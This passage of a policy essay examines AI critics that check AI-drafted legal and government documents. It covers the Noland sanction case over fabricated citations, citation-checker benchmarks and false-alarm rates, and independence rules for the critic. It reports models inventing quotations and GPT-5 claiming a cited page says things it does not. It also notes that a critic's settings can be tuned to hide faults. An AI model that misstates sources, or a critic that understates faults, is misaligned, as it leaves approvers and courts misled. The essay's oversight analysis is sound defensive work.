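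Green argues that when the oversight doesn't work, the rule requiring it does harm. An agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, which makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look legitimate without correcting it. When the algorithm then harms someone, the front-line employee who failed to catch the error tends to be blamed, while the agency that chose the system and the company that sold it can escape blame.

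Green was writing about algorithms that inform government decisions, not about drafting, so his argument needs a further step to apply to critics. Sceptics argue that an agency that buys a critic can tell a legislature or a court that its staff review every AI draft with the help of an error-checking system. In their view, this makes the AI drafter easier to defend, whether or not staff catch more errors than before, and makes the official who signs look more careless when something goes wrong.

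The extension is imperfect, because a person reviewing a risk score may have little to compare it with, whereas an approver can read the text and often open its sources. Green's remedy also leaves room for critics. He would replace reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, then submit both to public review before adoption. An office could meet that standard by testing whether its own approvers catch more faults with the critic than without it, but Green's argument rules out buying the critic and assuming that it helps.

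### Noland v. Land of the Free

One court case fits the sceptics' argument unusually well. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent in Los Angeles, sued the owners of two properties over her pay and the end of her employment, lost, and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed briefs full of invented quotations. The California Court of Appeal ruled against her on 12 September 2025 and published its opinion as a warning to other lawyers.

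According to the opinion in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (available from FindLaw), Mostafavi told the judges that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run the enhanced briefs through other AI platforms to check for errors. He admitted that he had not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from court cases were fabricated, and the reply brief also contained many fabricated quotations.

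Most of the cited cases were real but did not contain the quoted words. For example, the brief credited a 1989 decision with a warning against "frivolous litigation tactics". Neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision, which was about whether a real estate broker should pay his clients' legal fees. Other cases dealt with unrelated subjects, and a few did not exist.

The court ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion, and had the clerk send a copy to the State Bar. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with lawyers using AI appropriately, but held that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. Other courts and professional bodies have since had to spell out this duty in more detail.

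James Mixon, the managing attorney of the same appeal court, drew the broader lesson that "AI cannot verify AI" in a newspaper column, *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025). Writing in a personal capacity, he argues that Mostafavi's confidence in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok hid the fact that Mostafavi had not done his own job. According to Mixon, each system received properly formatted citations and had no way to detect that they were false.

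The opinion does not establish that much. It does not record what Mostafavi asked the other programs to look for, what they reported, or whether they could search a database of case law. A program with such access can look up whether a case exists, so Mixon's slogan is too strong as a general rule. Mostafavi also said he had not known that AI programs often invent legal sources, and the court accepted this, so he may never have asked the other programs to check whether his sources existed.

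It is also unclear whether the checkers caused Mostafavi to skip the reading. The evidence would look the same whether he trusted a clean report or never intended to read the brief. Noland illustrates how a document can go through several machine checks without any person reading it, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Compared with what?

Supporters reply that the sceptic has chosen the wrong comparison, because the careful approver who reads all 90 pages and then grows complacent may not exist. If officials already sign what they have barely read, a critic cannot reduce their attention much, and any fault it finds is a gain. In that case, *h* in the formula above is close to zero.

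Noland offers some support for this. The property owners' lawyers had a strong reason to expose the false quotations, yet they did not alert the court and seem to have learned of the problem only when the judges raised it, so the court awarded them none of the sanction money. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) write in *Who Checks the Citations?* that when filers do not verify their citations, the work shifts to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. They also point to cases in which lawyers said they had not checked an AI system's writing because they lacked time.

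People made mistakes before AI drafting too. The same researchers ran an AI citation checker on excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). It found more than ten citation slips that the lawyers had missed, including a reference to volume 216 of a series of law reports for a case in volume 276. These are small slips in otherwise good briefs, so they aren't evidence that the same lawyers would have overlooked an invented case. But they do show that a critic can catch errors even in careful human work.

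The reply is persuasive where approvers check very little, which may be true of the footnotes of long documents in most offices. It is weaker for the parts that approvers read with care, such as the main policy choices. It also assumes that present habits will not change. An office that installs a critic may give each approver more drafts, or decide that it no longer needs the colleague who used to read them first. The critic should then be compared with the review process that existed before it arrived. Sceptics add that a log of machine checks makes it easier to excuse an official who signed without checking, so exposure is less likely to cause a scandal and lead to reform.

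### What the sceptic predicts

These claims are specific enough to test. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same policy drafts, with the same planted errors, and equal time to review them, but give only one group a critic. They would set up the critic to miss some of the errors and raise some false critiques. The table lists the results a sceptic should expect and those that would count against the sceptical view.

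| Measure | Sceptic's prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that the critic missed | Officials with the critic find fewer of them than officials without it | Both groups find about the same number |
| False critiques | Officials accept them almost as often as correct ones, especially outside their own field | Officials reject most false critiques and keep most correct ones |
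| Passages with no critique | Officials with the critic spend less time on them | Reading time stays the same, or rises because the critic has saved time elsewhere |
| Confidence | A short or empty list makes officials surer of a faulty draft | Confidence follows the number of errors that remain |
| Warnings and training | The differences persist | The differences largely disappear |

The earlier experiments' evidence on false critiques is mixed. The summary labellers' results count against the sceptic's view, but the results of the contractors who worked with CriticGPT support it.

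Researchers would have to report the total and, separately, the errors that the critic missed. If drafts contain equal numbers of false references and weak arguments, the official from the arithmetic above, reading only the list, now finds 52.5% of all the faults, compared with 40% when she worked alone. A study that counted only the total would record a clear success, even though she now finds one weak argument in ten, where she used to find one in two.

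## The case for checking only what can be looked up, starting with citations

With a critic, the official in the arithmetic above caught more false references but fewer weak arguments. One response is to have the critic look only for false references. It would compare the draft with records, such as a database of court decisions, an index of journals or a table of official statistics, and people would judge whatever no record can settle.

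Hicks's classification of legal errors shows roughly which ones a lookup can catch. A database can expose invented and overturned cases, but people have to catch misstated cases and weak arguments. Hicks makes the same distinction about the Free Law Project's own tool, Citation Lookup, which finds a case and shows the user where to read it but does not test whether the case supports the claim.

The main attraction of this view is that an approver can repeat a lookup. The official who could not tell whether a trial was too small to support a claim can tell whether a volume of law reports has a case on a given page. She can open the record herself, so she doesn't need to be persuaded by the critique.

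The gaps in a narrow checker's review are also easier to see than those in a general critic's. A checker that reports "63 references, 58 matched, 5 not found" clearly has not assessed the eligibility rules. An official in a hurry may still trust the whole document because 58 references matched.

Checking whether a source supports the claim that cites it is hard to classify. Like a lookup, it compares a claim with a record, but the comparison takes reading and judgement. How much citation checking an office should hand to a machine depends largely on how well machines do this step.

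### How a citation checker works

A legal citation contains several claims, and a checker has to test them separately. Liu and colleagues give the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The reporter reference after the case name locates the decision in a published series of law reports, here volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, starting at page 762. The relevant passage should be on page 767, and lawyers call this page reference a pincite. The brackets give the court and the year.

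The checker begins by extracting these parts from the draft. Reporter references follow a fixed pattern, so ordinary code can find them, and another rule can pick out the page. The case name, any quotation, and the claim the citation is meant to support can be anywhere in the surrounding sentences, so Liu and colleagues used a language model to find them. They required it to copy exact strings from the brief so that it could not add mistakes of its own.

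The checker then looks up the reporter reference with a simple database query. The Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. According to Hicks, its service for developers compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million on record. This step catches non-existent citations, one of five types of error that Liu and colleagues drew from real court filings. In a Nevada case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case.

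A reference can also lead to a real case with a different name, so the checker compares the name in the draft with the name in the database. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number from the subscription database Westlaw that belongs to a New York case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Liu and colleagues call this a case name mismatch. Code can do most of the comparison, but it has to allow for variations such as "FOP Lodge No. 89" for "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89".

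To check a quotation, the checker needs the text of the opinion as well as its index entry, so that it can search for the quoted words. One plaintiff credited *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, with a phrase about courts' "inherent power to police themselves" that does not appear there. A search can find this kind of error without a language model, provided it ignores trivial differences such as "fact checking" and "factchecking". Such a search would have caught much of what went wrong in *Noland*.

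Next, the checker confirms that the passage is on the cited page. One of Liu and colleagues' examples of an incorrect pincite gives page 511 for a passage on page 514. Code can check this too if the text has page markers, but free copies often lack them because the official page numbers come from commercial publishers.

The last step is the support check. In another Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that people who sue for defamation must show exactly what was said and where it came from. The case is real and the reference is correct, but the decision contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words. Liu and colleagues call this a content misrepresentation. A text search cannot find this kind of error, so the step needs a language model or a human reader.

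A citation can pass all of these checks and still point to a decision that a higher court has overturned. CourtListener does not yet record this, so lawyers pay for a commercial citator. Hicks reports that the Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

### Testing checkers on planted errors

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems do this work. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs written before AI drafting was common, and planted errors of all five types in half of them. They also added 300 statements that language models had written about what a given case decided, and checked each one against Westlaw. Only 42 were correct. Of the benchmark's 4,499 citations, 1,107 are bad.

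The researchers tested several models as agents that chose each step from a set of tools, including citation lookup, searches of CourtListener and the web, and searches within an opinion. After each step, the agent updated a record that marked every citation, quotation and claim as correct, hallucinated or pending. It had at most 30 steps per excerpt, and a typical excerpt contained two citations.

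GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, found 84.4% of the errors when run as an agent, and 40.8% of its flags were correct. Without tools, it found 58.2% of the errors. The researchers also ran Anthropic's Claude Code agent with the Opus 4.8 model and a similar limit on steps. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. An approver using GPT-5 would have spent more than half of her checking time on sound passages, while Claude Code would have missed more than a third of the errors.

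The table shows recall for each type of error.

| Error | Check that exposes it | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Database lookup | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | Database lookup | 100% | 83.8% |
| Verbatim misquote | Search of the opinion | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Incorrect pincite | Search of the opinion with page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | Support check | 83.2% | 66.4% |

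These figures come from the latest version of the paper. In an earlier blog post, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 had a recall of 82.8% overall and only 18.2% on page references. The newer page figure has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is still a rough estimate.

GPT-5's perfect scores on the two lookup errors support the narrow view, though the planted errors were somewhat easy. For the non-existent citations, the researchers invented the series of law reports as well as the volume and page numbers, whereas a drafter's invented citation is more likely to name a real series. But the misquotes were harder to catch than many in practice, because the researchers changed only a word or two. The brief in *Noland* contained whole sentences that no court had written.

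Claude Code also missed some of the lookup errors. The researchers altered only citations that CourtListener contained, so a simple program that queried the database for every reference should have exposed nearly all of the false ones. An agent decides what to look up, and can skip a citation or misread a result. Similar lapses account for 30.6% of the errors that GPT-5 missed. It stopped before it had checked every citation, overlooked part of one, or returned its answer in the wrong format. An office that wants every reference looked up has good reason to use ordinary code for the lookups and a model only for the steps that need one.

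#### The step limit

GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of the test excerpts. The researchers attributed 36.7% of its misses to running out of steps before it had verified the citation. A higher limit would probably raise recall, but at a higher cost.

Repeated searches used up part of the budget. In 39.7% of the test excerpts, GPT-5 looked up the same citation more than once. When a search came back empty, it often ran the same search again instead of concluding that the citation was false. Only 7.4% of Claude Code's tool calls were exact repeats, but it wasted others by guessing the names of tools that did not exist.

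Whole documents would make this worse. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations, and they expect the agents' inefficiency and lapses to grow with the number of citations. GPT-5 takes about 15 steps for a typical two citations, so at that rate a brief of that length would take about 7,500 steps.

#### Real cases that the database lacks

A lookup can prove that a case exists, but an empty result doesn't prove that the case was made up. Of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs the researchers collected, a search of CourtListener found no match for 2,854, or about 10%. Most of these use numbers from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. A checker that called every missing case a fabrication would therefore have raised a false alarm on about one in ten citations in briefs by experienced appeal lawyers.

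The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code about 11%. The better agents searched beyond CourtListener before deciding. GPT-5 could not find a 2006 decision called *Walters v. Benedict College* there, so it searched the web and found a federal court document that quotes the same Westlaw number. GPT-5 verified 40 of the 132 through such sources and left 33 as pending.

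"Pending" is more useful to an approver than a forced yes or no. If a report separates citations that conflict with the record from citations missing from the database, she can take the conflicts seriously first, since a missing citation may only need a search in a better database.

Better access to court records would help both people and software check citations. The US federal courts charge by the page for their records, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. According to one Canadian ruling, checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". However, Liu and colleagues reported in a blog post that CanLII did not then allow automated access, so an open-source checker could not use it.

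### What happens when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are bad, because the researchers wanted a balanced test. Real drafts usually have a smaller share of bad citations. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had eight successive versions of ChatGPT write legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and checked more than 8,000 citations for non-existent cases and mismatched names. The early GPT-3.5 versions got around 25% wrong. The error rate fell to 1.23% for the best version, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for the more recent GPT-5.1.

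A checker's precision on the benchmark does not carry over to a cleaner document, as the earlier example with 522 references suggested. The figure that might carry over is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound citations that the checker wrongly flags. The paper does not give it for the whole benchmark, but it follows from the other numbers. If *b* is the share of bad citations, *R* is recall and *P* is precision, then

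false-alarm rate = *R* × *b* × (1 − *P*) ÷ (*P* × (1 − *b*)).

Among 1,000 citations with the benchmark's mix, 246 are bad and 754 are sound. GPT-5 flags 84.4% of the bad ones, about 208. Since 40.8% of its flags are correct, it raises about 509 in total and wrongly flags about 301 of the sound citations, or 40%. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 6.4% for Claude Code.

The next table applies these rates to two documents with 1,000 citations each, one with 6.6% bad citations, as in GPT-5.1's drafts, and one with 2%. The results are approximate.

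| Checker | Share of citations that are bad | Bad citations found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 25% (benchmark) | 208 of 246 | 301 | 41% |
| GPT-5 agent | 6.6% | 55 of 66 | 373 | 13% |
| GPT-5 agent | 2% | 17 of 20 | 392 | 4% |
| Claude Code | 25% (benchmark) | 155 of 246 | 48 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 6.6% | 41 of 66 | 60 | 41% |
| Claude Code | 2% | 13 of 20 | 63 | 17% |

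If 2% of 1,000 citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 GPT-5 flags would be false, as would five of every six Claude Code flags. Suppose an official needs five minutes to check a flagged citation. Checking Claude Code's 76 flags would take her a little over six hours. Checking GPT-5's 409 flags would take about 34 hours and find four more bad citations. Checking all 1,000 citations by hand would take about 83 hours, so either tool saves time, but few offices would put up with GPT-5's rate of false flags.

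These numbers could be too high or too low. The benchmark counts flagged passages, and a checker can flag several for one citation, but the calculation treats each flag as one citation. The 300 statements by language models are mostly wrong and unlike ordinary prose in a brief, so the false-alarm rate on a real draft may differ. The calculation also assumes that recall stays the same when the mix of errors changes, but an agent finds far fewer wrong pages than invented cases.

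The benchmark also can't show which checks cause the false alarms. The models marked passages as bad without naming the type of error, so the researchers could calculate recall for each type but not precision. This matters because, on the narrow view, lookups should raise few false alarms and support checks should raise many. Tests of a single kind of check give a clearer answer.

### Does the source support the claim?

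*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested support checks on their own, using real citations that directly support a claim, taken from court opinions and legal briefs. The easy version replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. The medium version, possible only for the opinions, replaced it with another case that the same opinion cites nearby. The hard version kept the case and changed only the page. The model received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the citation was on point. Unlike in LePhantomCite, missing page numbers could not explain a mistake.

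Fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the easy errors and 74–93% of the medium ones, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs. They also flagged 4–44% of the sound citations in the opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false-alarm rate but caught the fewest wrong pages in the opinions, while GPT-4o caught the most but flagged about a third of the sound citations. Extended reasoning raised the share of wrong pages that GPT-5.4 caught in the opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%, with slightly fewer false alarms.

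One of GPT-5's mistakes shows how such a check can mislead an approver. A passage quoted a court's rule that judges must analyse statements in context, and cited a decision about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something very like the rule, which would have convinced a reader who checked only the explanation. In about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 also claimed that the page contained words that are not there.

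Most of the hard examples contained a direct quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words appear nowhere on the cited page. A plain text search would have flagged nearly all of them, which is a strong reason to run that search first instead of relying on the model to check quotations.

Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the page, to accept a citation only if the page supported the specific claim, and not to say that a page "expressly states" something unless it did. These stricter instructions raised both recall on wrong pages and false alarms for every model. On the opinions, GPT-5's recall rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged three times as many sound citations as before.

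Citing the wrong page of the right case is also a less serious error than citing a case that does not support the claim, since a reader can often find the passage a few pages away. Some of the altered pages may support the claim by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time, so the models may do slightly better than their scores.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) is a second test of support checks, in which models had to decide whether a court decision supports a short summary of it. The researchers had a model generate 3,396 claims from 85 decisions of New York's highest court, in the style of the summaries lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The decision supports a quarter of the claims, contradicts half, and does not address the rest. Seven models sorted the claims using the full text of the decision, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash,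 was right 97% of the time. It had also extracted the real examples on which the researchers based the claims, which may have helped it.

The models were much better at spotting claims that the decision contradicts than claims it does not address. On average, they passed 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the unaddressed ones. Llama 3.3, the worst, passed nearly half of the unaddressed claims. Missing support is the more relevant failure for an approver. If the plaintiffs are right, HHS's sentence about body literacy and abstinence is an example.

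Demir and Canbaz examined the claims that nearly all the models got wrong and found that the models sometimes relied on general knowledge of the law. One claim described a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only a section number from New York's traffic law, but models that could identify the offense from the number marked the claim as supported. The claim is true, so a reader might excuse the answer. But relying on general knowledge is dangerous when a claim fits the law in general and the cited case doesn't address the point.

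Support checks therefore work best as a guide to reading. A tool can put the claim next to the cited page and flag the pair if they do not seem to match. An official can then read both passages in a minute or two, without relying on the model's explanation. If the tool raises no flag, she still has to read the sources behind the claims that matter most. The tool would also take up some of her time, since even the lowest false-alarm rate in Verma's test, 4.1%, would produce about 40 false alarms in a document with 980 sound citations.

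### Tools that offices can use now

Commercial products already combine the two methods. In March, the software company BriefCatch (2026) announced RealityCheck, which first looks up citations to cases and federal statutes and compares volume numbers, courts and case names. An AI model then checks whether quotations appear in the opinion and whether the case supports the claim. BriefCatch sells the tool to lawyers and also offers it to courts that use its software.

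The company tested RealityCheck on a brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a case in which a federal appeals court had already listed the lawyer's errors. It says the tool found every error involving legal authorities that the court had identified, and seven more. The test covered only one brief, which the company chose, and the announcement does not include the number of sound citations the tool flagged. The calculation above suggests that buyers should ask for this number.

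A free alternative is Mellea-LRC, which two master's students at the Georgia Institute of Technology built with a framework from IBM. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), the tool extracts the case citations, checks that each one is real, and then checks whether it supports the text. The developers write rules for the model's output as ordinary code, and the framework reruns the model until its output satisfies them. The team tried the tool on 26 court filings that contained false citations, and it takes about eight minutes per document. The announcement does not report recall or precision.

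The same framework can run small models on a laptop, which would suit an office that cannot send drafts to an outside company. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, found only 58.1% of the non-existent citations and 49.1% of the mismatched names, even with access to the database. Because a small model may not run the lookups and compare the results reliably, a tool built on one needs code to do both.

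An official who doubts a single reference does not need any of these. Hicks points out that anyone can paste a citation into Citation Lookup, although it checks only the first one in a longer passage. The Free Law Project also offers a connector that lets several popular AI assistants look up cases in CourtListener instead of guessing.

### Statutes, studies and statistics

American case law suits this method unusually well because published decisions have standard references and a large free database holds most of them. Government reports rely on other sources, and the method works better for some of these than for others.

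Statutes are the closest match because each section has a number, legislatures publish the text, and code can compare a quotation with it. BriefCatch already looks up federal statutes. The checker must use the version in force on the relevant date, because a legislature can amend a section without changing its number. The support check is less well tested here, since Verma left out statutes and regulations and LePhantomCite covers only case citations. A checker could confirm, for example, that a notice correctly quotes Congress's condition for the teen pregnancy grants, but whether the body literacy requirement meets that condition is a matter of argument.

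Scientific studies are harder to look up. Authors write references in many formats, and *GhostCite* (2026) adds that the databases are incomplete and inconsistent, which makes accurate automatic checking difficult at scale. *GhostCite* introduces CiteVerifier, an open-source tool for the task. Another system, CiteAudit, works in stages and starts a more resource-intensive search only when a lighter one fails. According to the news site The Decoder, one agent searches the web and retrieves the five most relevant results, and another compares the reference with them character by character. A further agent searches scholarly databases such as Google Scholar only if the answer is still unclear.

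The Decoder reports that under laboratory conditions GPT-5.2 caught about 91% of fake references and rejected none of 3,586 genuine ones, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 0.1%. If these rates held for a report with 1,000 references, 20 of them fake, the checker would find about 18 fakes and raise at most one false alarm. The test covered academic references under controlled conditions, so the checker would probably do worse on a report that also cites web pages, internal documents and old pamphlets. Still, compared with the 6% and 40% false-alarm rates above, this result suggests that checking whether a source exists can be far more precise than also checking whether it supports the claim.

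A checker would have flagged three of the five faulty references in the HHS notices only if it compared the journal as well as the title. If the office had access to the full text, the checker could then have retrieved the real article and tested whether it supported the claim. Researchers rarely give a page number when they cite a study, so the model would have to search the whole article for the relevant finding. It would also have to check that the participants matched those in the claim, because a study of adults might be cited in support of a programme for teenagers.

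Statistics have no standard reference. A report may give a figure and name only the agency that published it, so the checker has to find the right table, year, edition and unit before it can make an exact comparison. Suppose a draft states that teenage births in a state fell by 12% over five years, and the official table shows 25 births per 1,000 girls at the start and 22 at the end. A program can confirm the 12% instantly. If somebody has written the rules, it can also catch a draft that reports this fall of three births per 1,000 as "three per cent", or that compares the first year's original figure with a later year's revised one.

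Offices could make checking numbers easier by requiring the drafter to record the table, row and edition behind each one. The checker would then know exactly where to look, and could ask about any number without a record. The record would not help with a claim that births fell because of a particular programme, since the table contains no information about the cause. Somebody who knows the research on such programmes would have to judge whether the evidence supports that claim.

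## The case that the critic must be independent of the drafter

A database of court decisions catches invented cases partly because its contents don't depend on which AI system wrote the brief. When a critic goes beyond such records and judges whether a clinical trial was large enough or a reason good enough, it relies on a language model, as the drafter did. If both models have learned the same wrong thing, the critic will not notice the shared error.

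The case for an independent critic is convincing when the critic reports no problems. If the critic would have made the same mistake as the drafter, an empty list of problems gives the approver little assurance. Advocates of independence go further and hold that a check is worth only as much as its separation from what it checks. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a critic built on the drafter's model can still notice that a column of figures does not add up, and a separate critic that handles statistics badly will be little help with a statistical analysis.

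Using a separate model is also not enough. A drafting office that writes the critic's instructions can steer it away from the weak part of the draft. A company that sells both systems has a reason not to expose its own drafter's faults, and a staff assistant who edits the critiques may remove the most important one. Other professions have dealt with similar problems for decades, and their rules help define what "independent" should mean.

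### Auditors, software testers and banks

American companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside accountant audit their books. The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), does not recognise an accountant as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt that the accountant could judge impartially. The SEC (2021) looks first at whether the accountant shares interests with the client or has conflicting ones, audits their own work, or acts as the client's manager, employee or advocate. A later copy of the rule, the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, has the same test.

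The SEC's auditor independence rules are in force but under review. According to *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026), Kurt Hohl told a conference in June that his office was examining the rules because private equity firms are investing in accounting firms and because companies and auditors are adopting AI. He denied that the SEC wants to weaken them.

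Engineers who build software for spacecraft and weapons have their work checked through independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification tests whether the software matches its specification, and validation tests whether it does what its users need. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Checkers are technically independent if they took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They are managerially independent if they work outside the organisation that develops the software and decide for themselves what to examine, and financially independent if the developer does not control their budget.

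NASA still uses this division. Its *SWE-141* requires IV&V for the agency's most important projects, including human spaceflight, and the checkers cannot belong to a company associated with the developer. The requirement is in revision D of NASA's software rules, the latest listed in the agency's handbook. The engineering association IEEE (2024) has an active general standard on verification and validation. Malaysia's government has similar terms for its software projects, and Jabatan Digital Negara's *Definition of V&V and IV&V* adds operational to the usual three kinds of independence.

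Banks use the term "effective challenge" for expert criticism of the statistical models behind their decisions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators. Under the new guidance, effective challenge comes from people with the right expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed.

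The bank guidance is a weaker precedent than the other two. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance. The regulators also excluded generative AI from it because the technology is new and changing quickly. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks relied heavily on the 2011 text, so the idea had influence. But an office cannot cite the guidance as requiring someone to challenge its AI critic's work.

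### Five parts of independence

#### A different model and developer

The Shuttle committee wanted checkers to have their own tools. Where they had to share one with the developers, it called for extra tests to make sure the shared tool did not hide errors. An AI drafter and critic built on the same model share the tool that matters most. The bank regulators similarly warn about models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, because one fault can affect them all at once.

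A critic sold under a different brand may not be much more independent, though. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose answers resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

The evidence that a fresh perspective helps comes mostly from experience. NASA reports that new tools and perspectives uncovered serious problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station that its best engineers had missed, some of them found well after the systems went into use. However, NASA's checkers have an interest in this conclusion, and the account does not compare independent checkers with equally skilled ones from inside the project.

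#### The original sources

*Arbuckle v Tanner* shows why a critic needs more than the drafter's version of the evidence. In that case, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* points out that nobody found the problem by rereading the same document more closely.

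A critic that receives only the drafter's summary of a study can check the draft against that summary, but, like someone rereading the false transcript, it cannot tell whether the summary matches the study.

#### Instructions from outside the drafting office

Managerially independent checkers choose which parts of a system to test, which methods to use and which problems to raise. With an AI critic, whoever writes its instructions and sets the threshold at which it reports a fault makes these choices. Changing a single number could make CriticGPT report more or fewer faults. A drafting office with a deadline would have a good reason to make its critic report fewer, and the approver would see only a shorter list of faults.

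#### No shared commercial interest

The SEC disqualifies an auditor that has any direct investment in its client, or in which the client has invested. Even so, companies choose and pay their auditors, which SEC commissioners Lee and Crenshaw call an obvious and inherent conflict of interest. An office would recreate the conflict if one company supplied both the drafter and the critic, or if the drafting team paid for the critic and could cancel it.

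A separate reporting line does not by itself make a critic independent. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, the office responsible for safety and quality reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme. But the programme paid for some of the office's checking, so the committee did not consider it financially independent.

#### Critiques that reach the approver unedited

The committee recommended that checkers give their findings to developers and management at the same time. If the drafting office receives the critiques first, it can fix the easy problems and delete the awkward critiques before the approver knows they existed. The office should be able to reply to a critique but not remove it. Allowing replies is a small step towards letting the approver hear both sides.

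### What governments require so far

One short web search and one short news search found no rule from 2025 or 2026 in which a government, court or procurement body sets terms for an AI reviewer's independence. Individual contracts or internal manuals may still contain such terms.

The closest rules concern what people must check. The US Department of the Interior (2026) advises staff to validate AI answers against independent sources and suggests asking the model which references it used, which is useful only if someone looks them up. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) tells reviewers to check the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, amounts and policy citations. In Australia, the government's legal service, AGS (2024), notes that lawyers who use generative AI for written submissions in New South Wales courts must verify that every citation exists,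 is accurate and is relevant. A lawyer could comply with that rule while using a citation checker from the company that supplied the drafter.

### A specimen requirement

A ministry could put the five parts into its own rules in fewer than 200 words. The wording below is an illustration.

An office that uses an AI critic before approving a document must run the drafter and the critic on models from different developers. The critic must have access to the original sources that the draft cites, and the drafter's summaries do not count. An official outside the drafting office must set the critic's instructions and its threshold for reporting a fault, and nobody else may change them. The critic's supplier must not sell the drafter or share an owner with a company that does, and the drafting office must not control the critic's budget. The approver must receive every critique as the critic wrote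 it, no later than the drafting office does, though the drafting office may add replies. The file must record every critique and the models, sources and instructions that the office used. An office that cannot meet any of these terms must obtain a written waiver with an end date.

Without the last term, nobody could tell whether the office had followed the other five, although the term itself adds nothing to the critic's independence. Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* distinguishes between a written rule, the mechanism that carries it out, and evidence that the mechanism operated.

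That evidence is often missing. A Treasury watchdog found no documented impact assessment for two of the five high-impact AI systems it examined at the US tax agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Divergent Options' *Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (2026), a proposal about military purchasing, starts from a similar concern that a signature may not show which checks took place.

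### A ministry that buys both systems from one supplier

A transport ministry might buy a drafter and a critic as a package, both running on the supplier's own model. The critic, on the supplier's standard settings, would read the draft and the drafter's notes on its sources, then send its critiques back to the drafter, which would rewrite the text. The approver would see a clean document and a message that the system had resolved 14 issues.

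| Term | The package as delivered | What the ministry could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Different developers | Fails, because both systems use one model | Have the supplier run the critic on another developer's model |
| 2. Original sources | Fails, because the critic has only the drafter's notes | Connect the critic to statutes, journals and official statistics |
| 3. Outside instructions | Fails, because the supplier chose the settings | Have the internal audit unit write them, and forbid unannounced changes in the contract |
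| 4. No shared interest | Fails, because one company sells both | Buy one of the two elsewhere |
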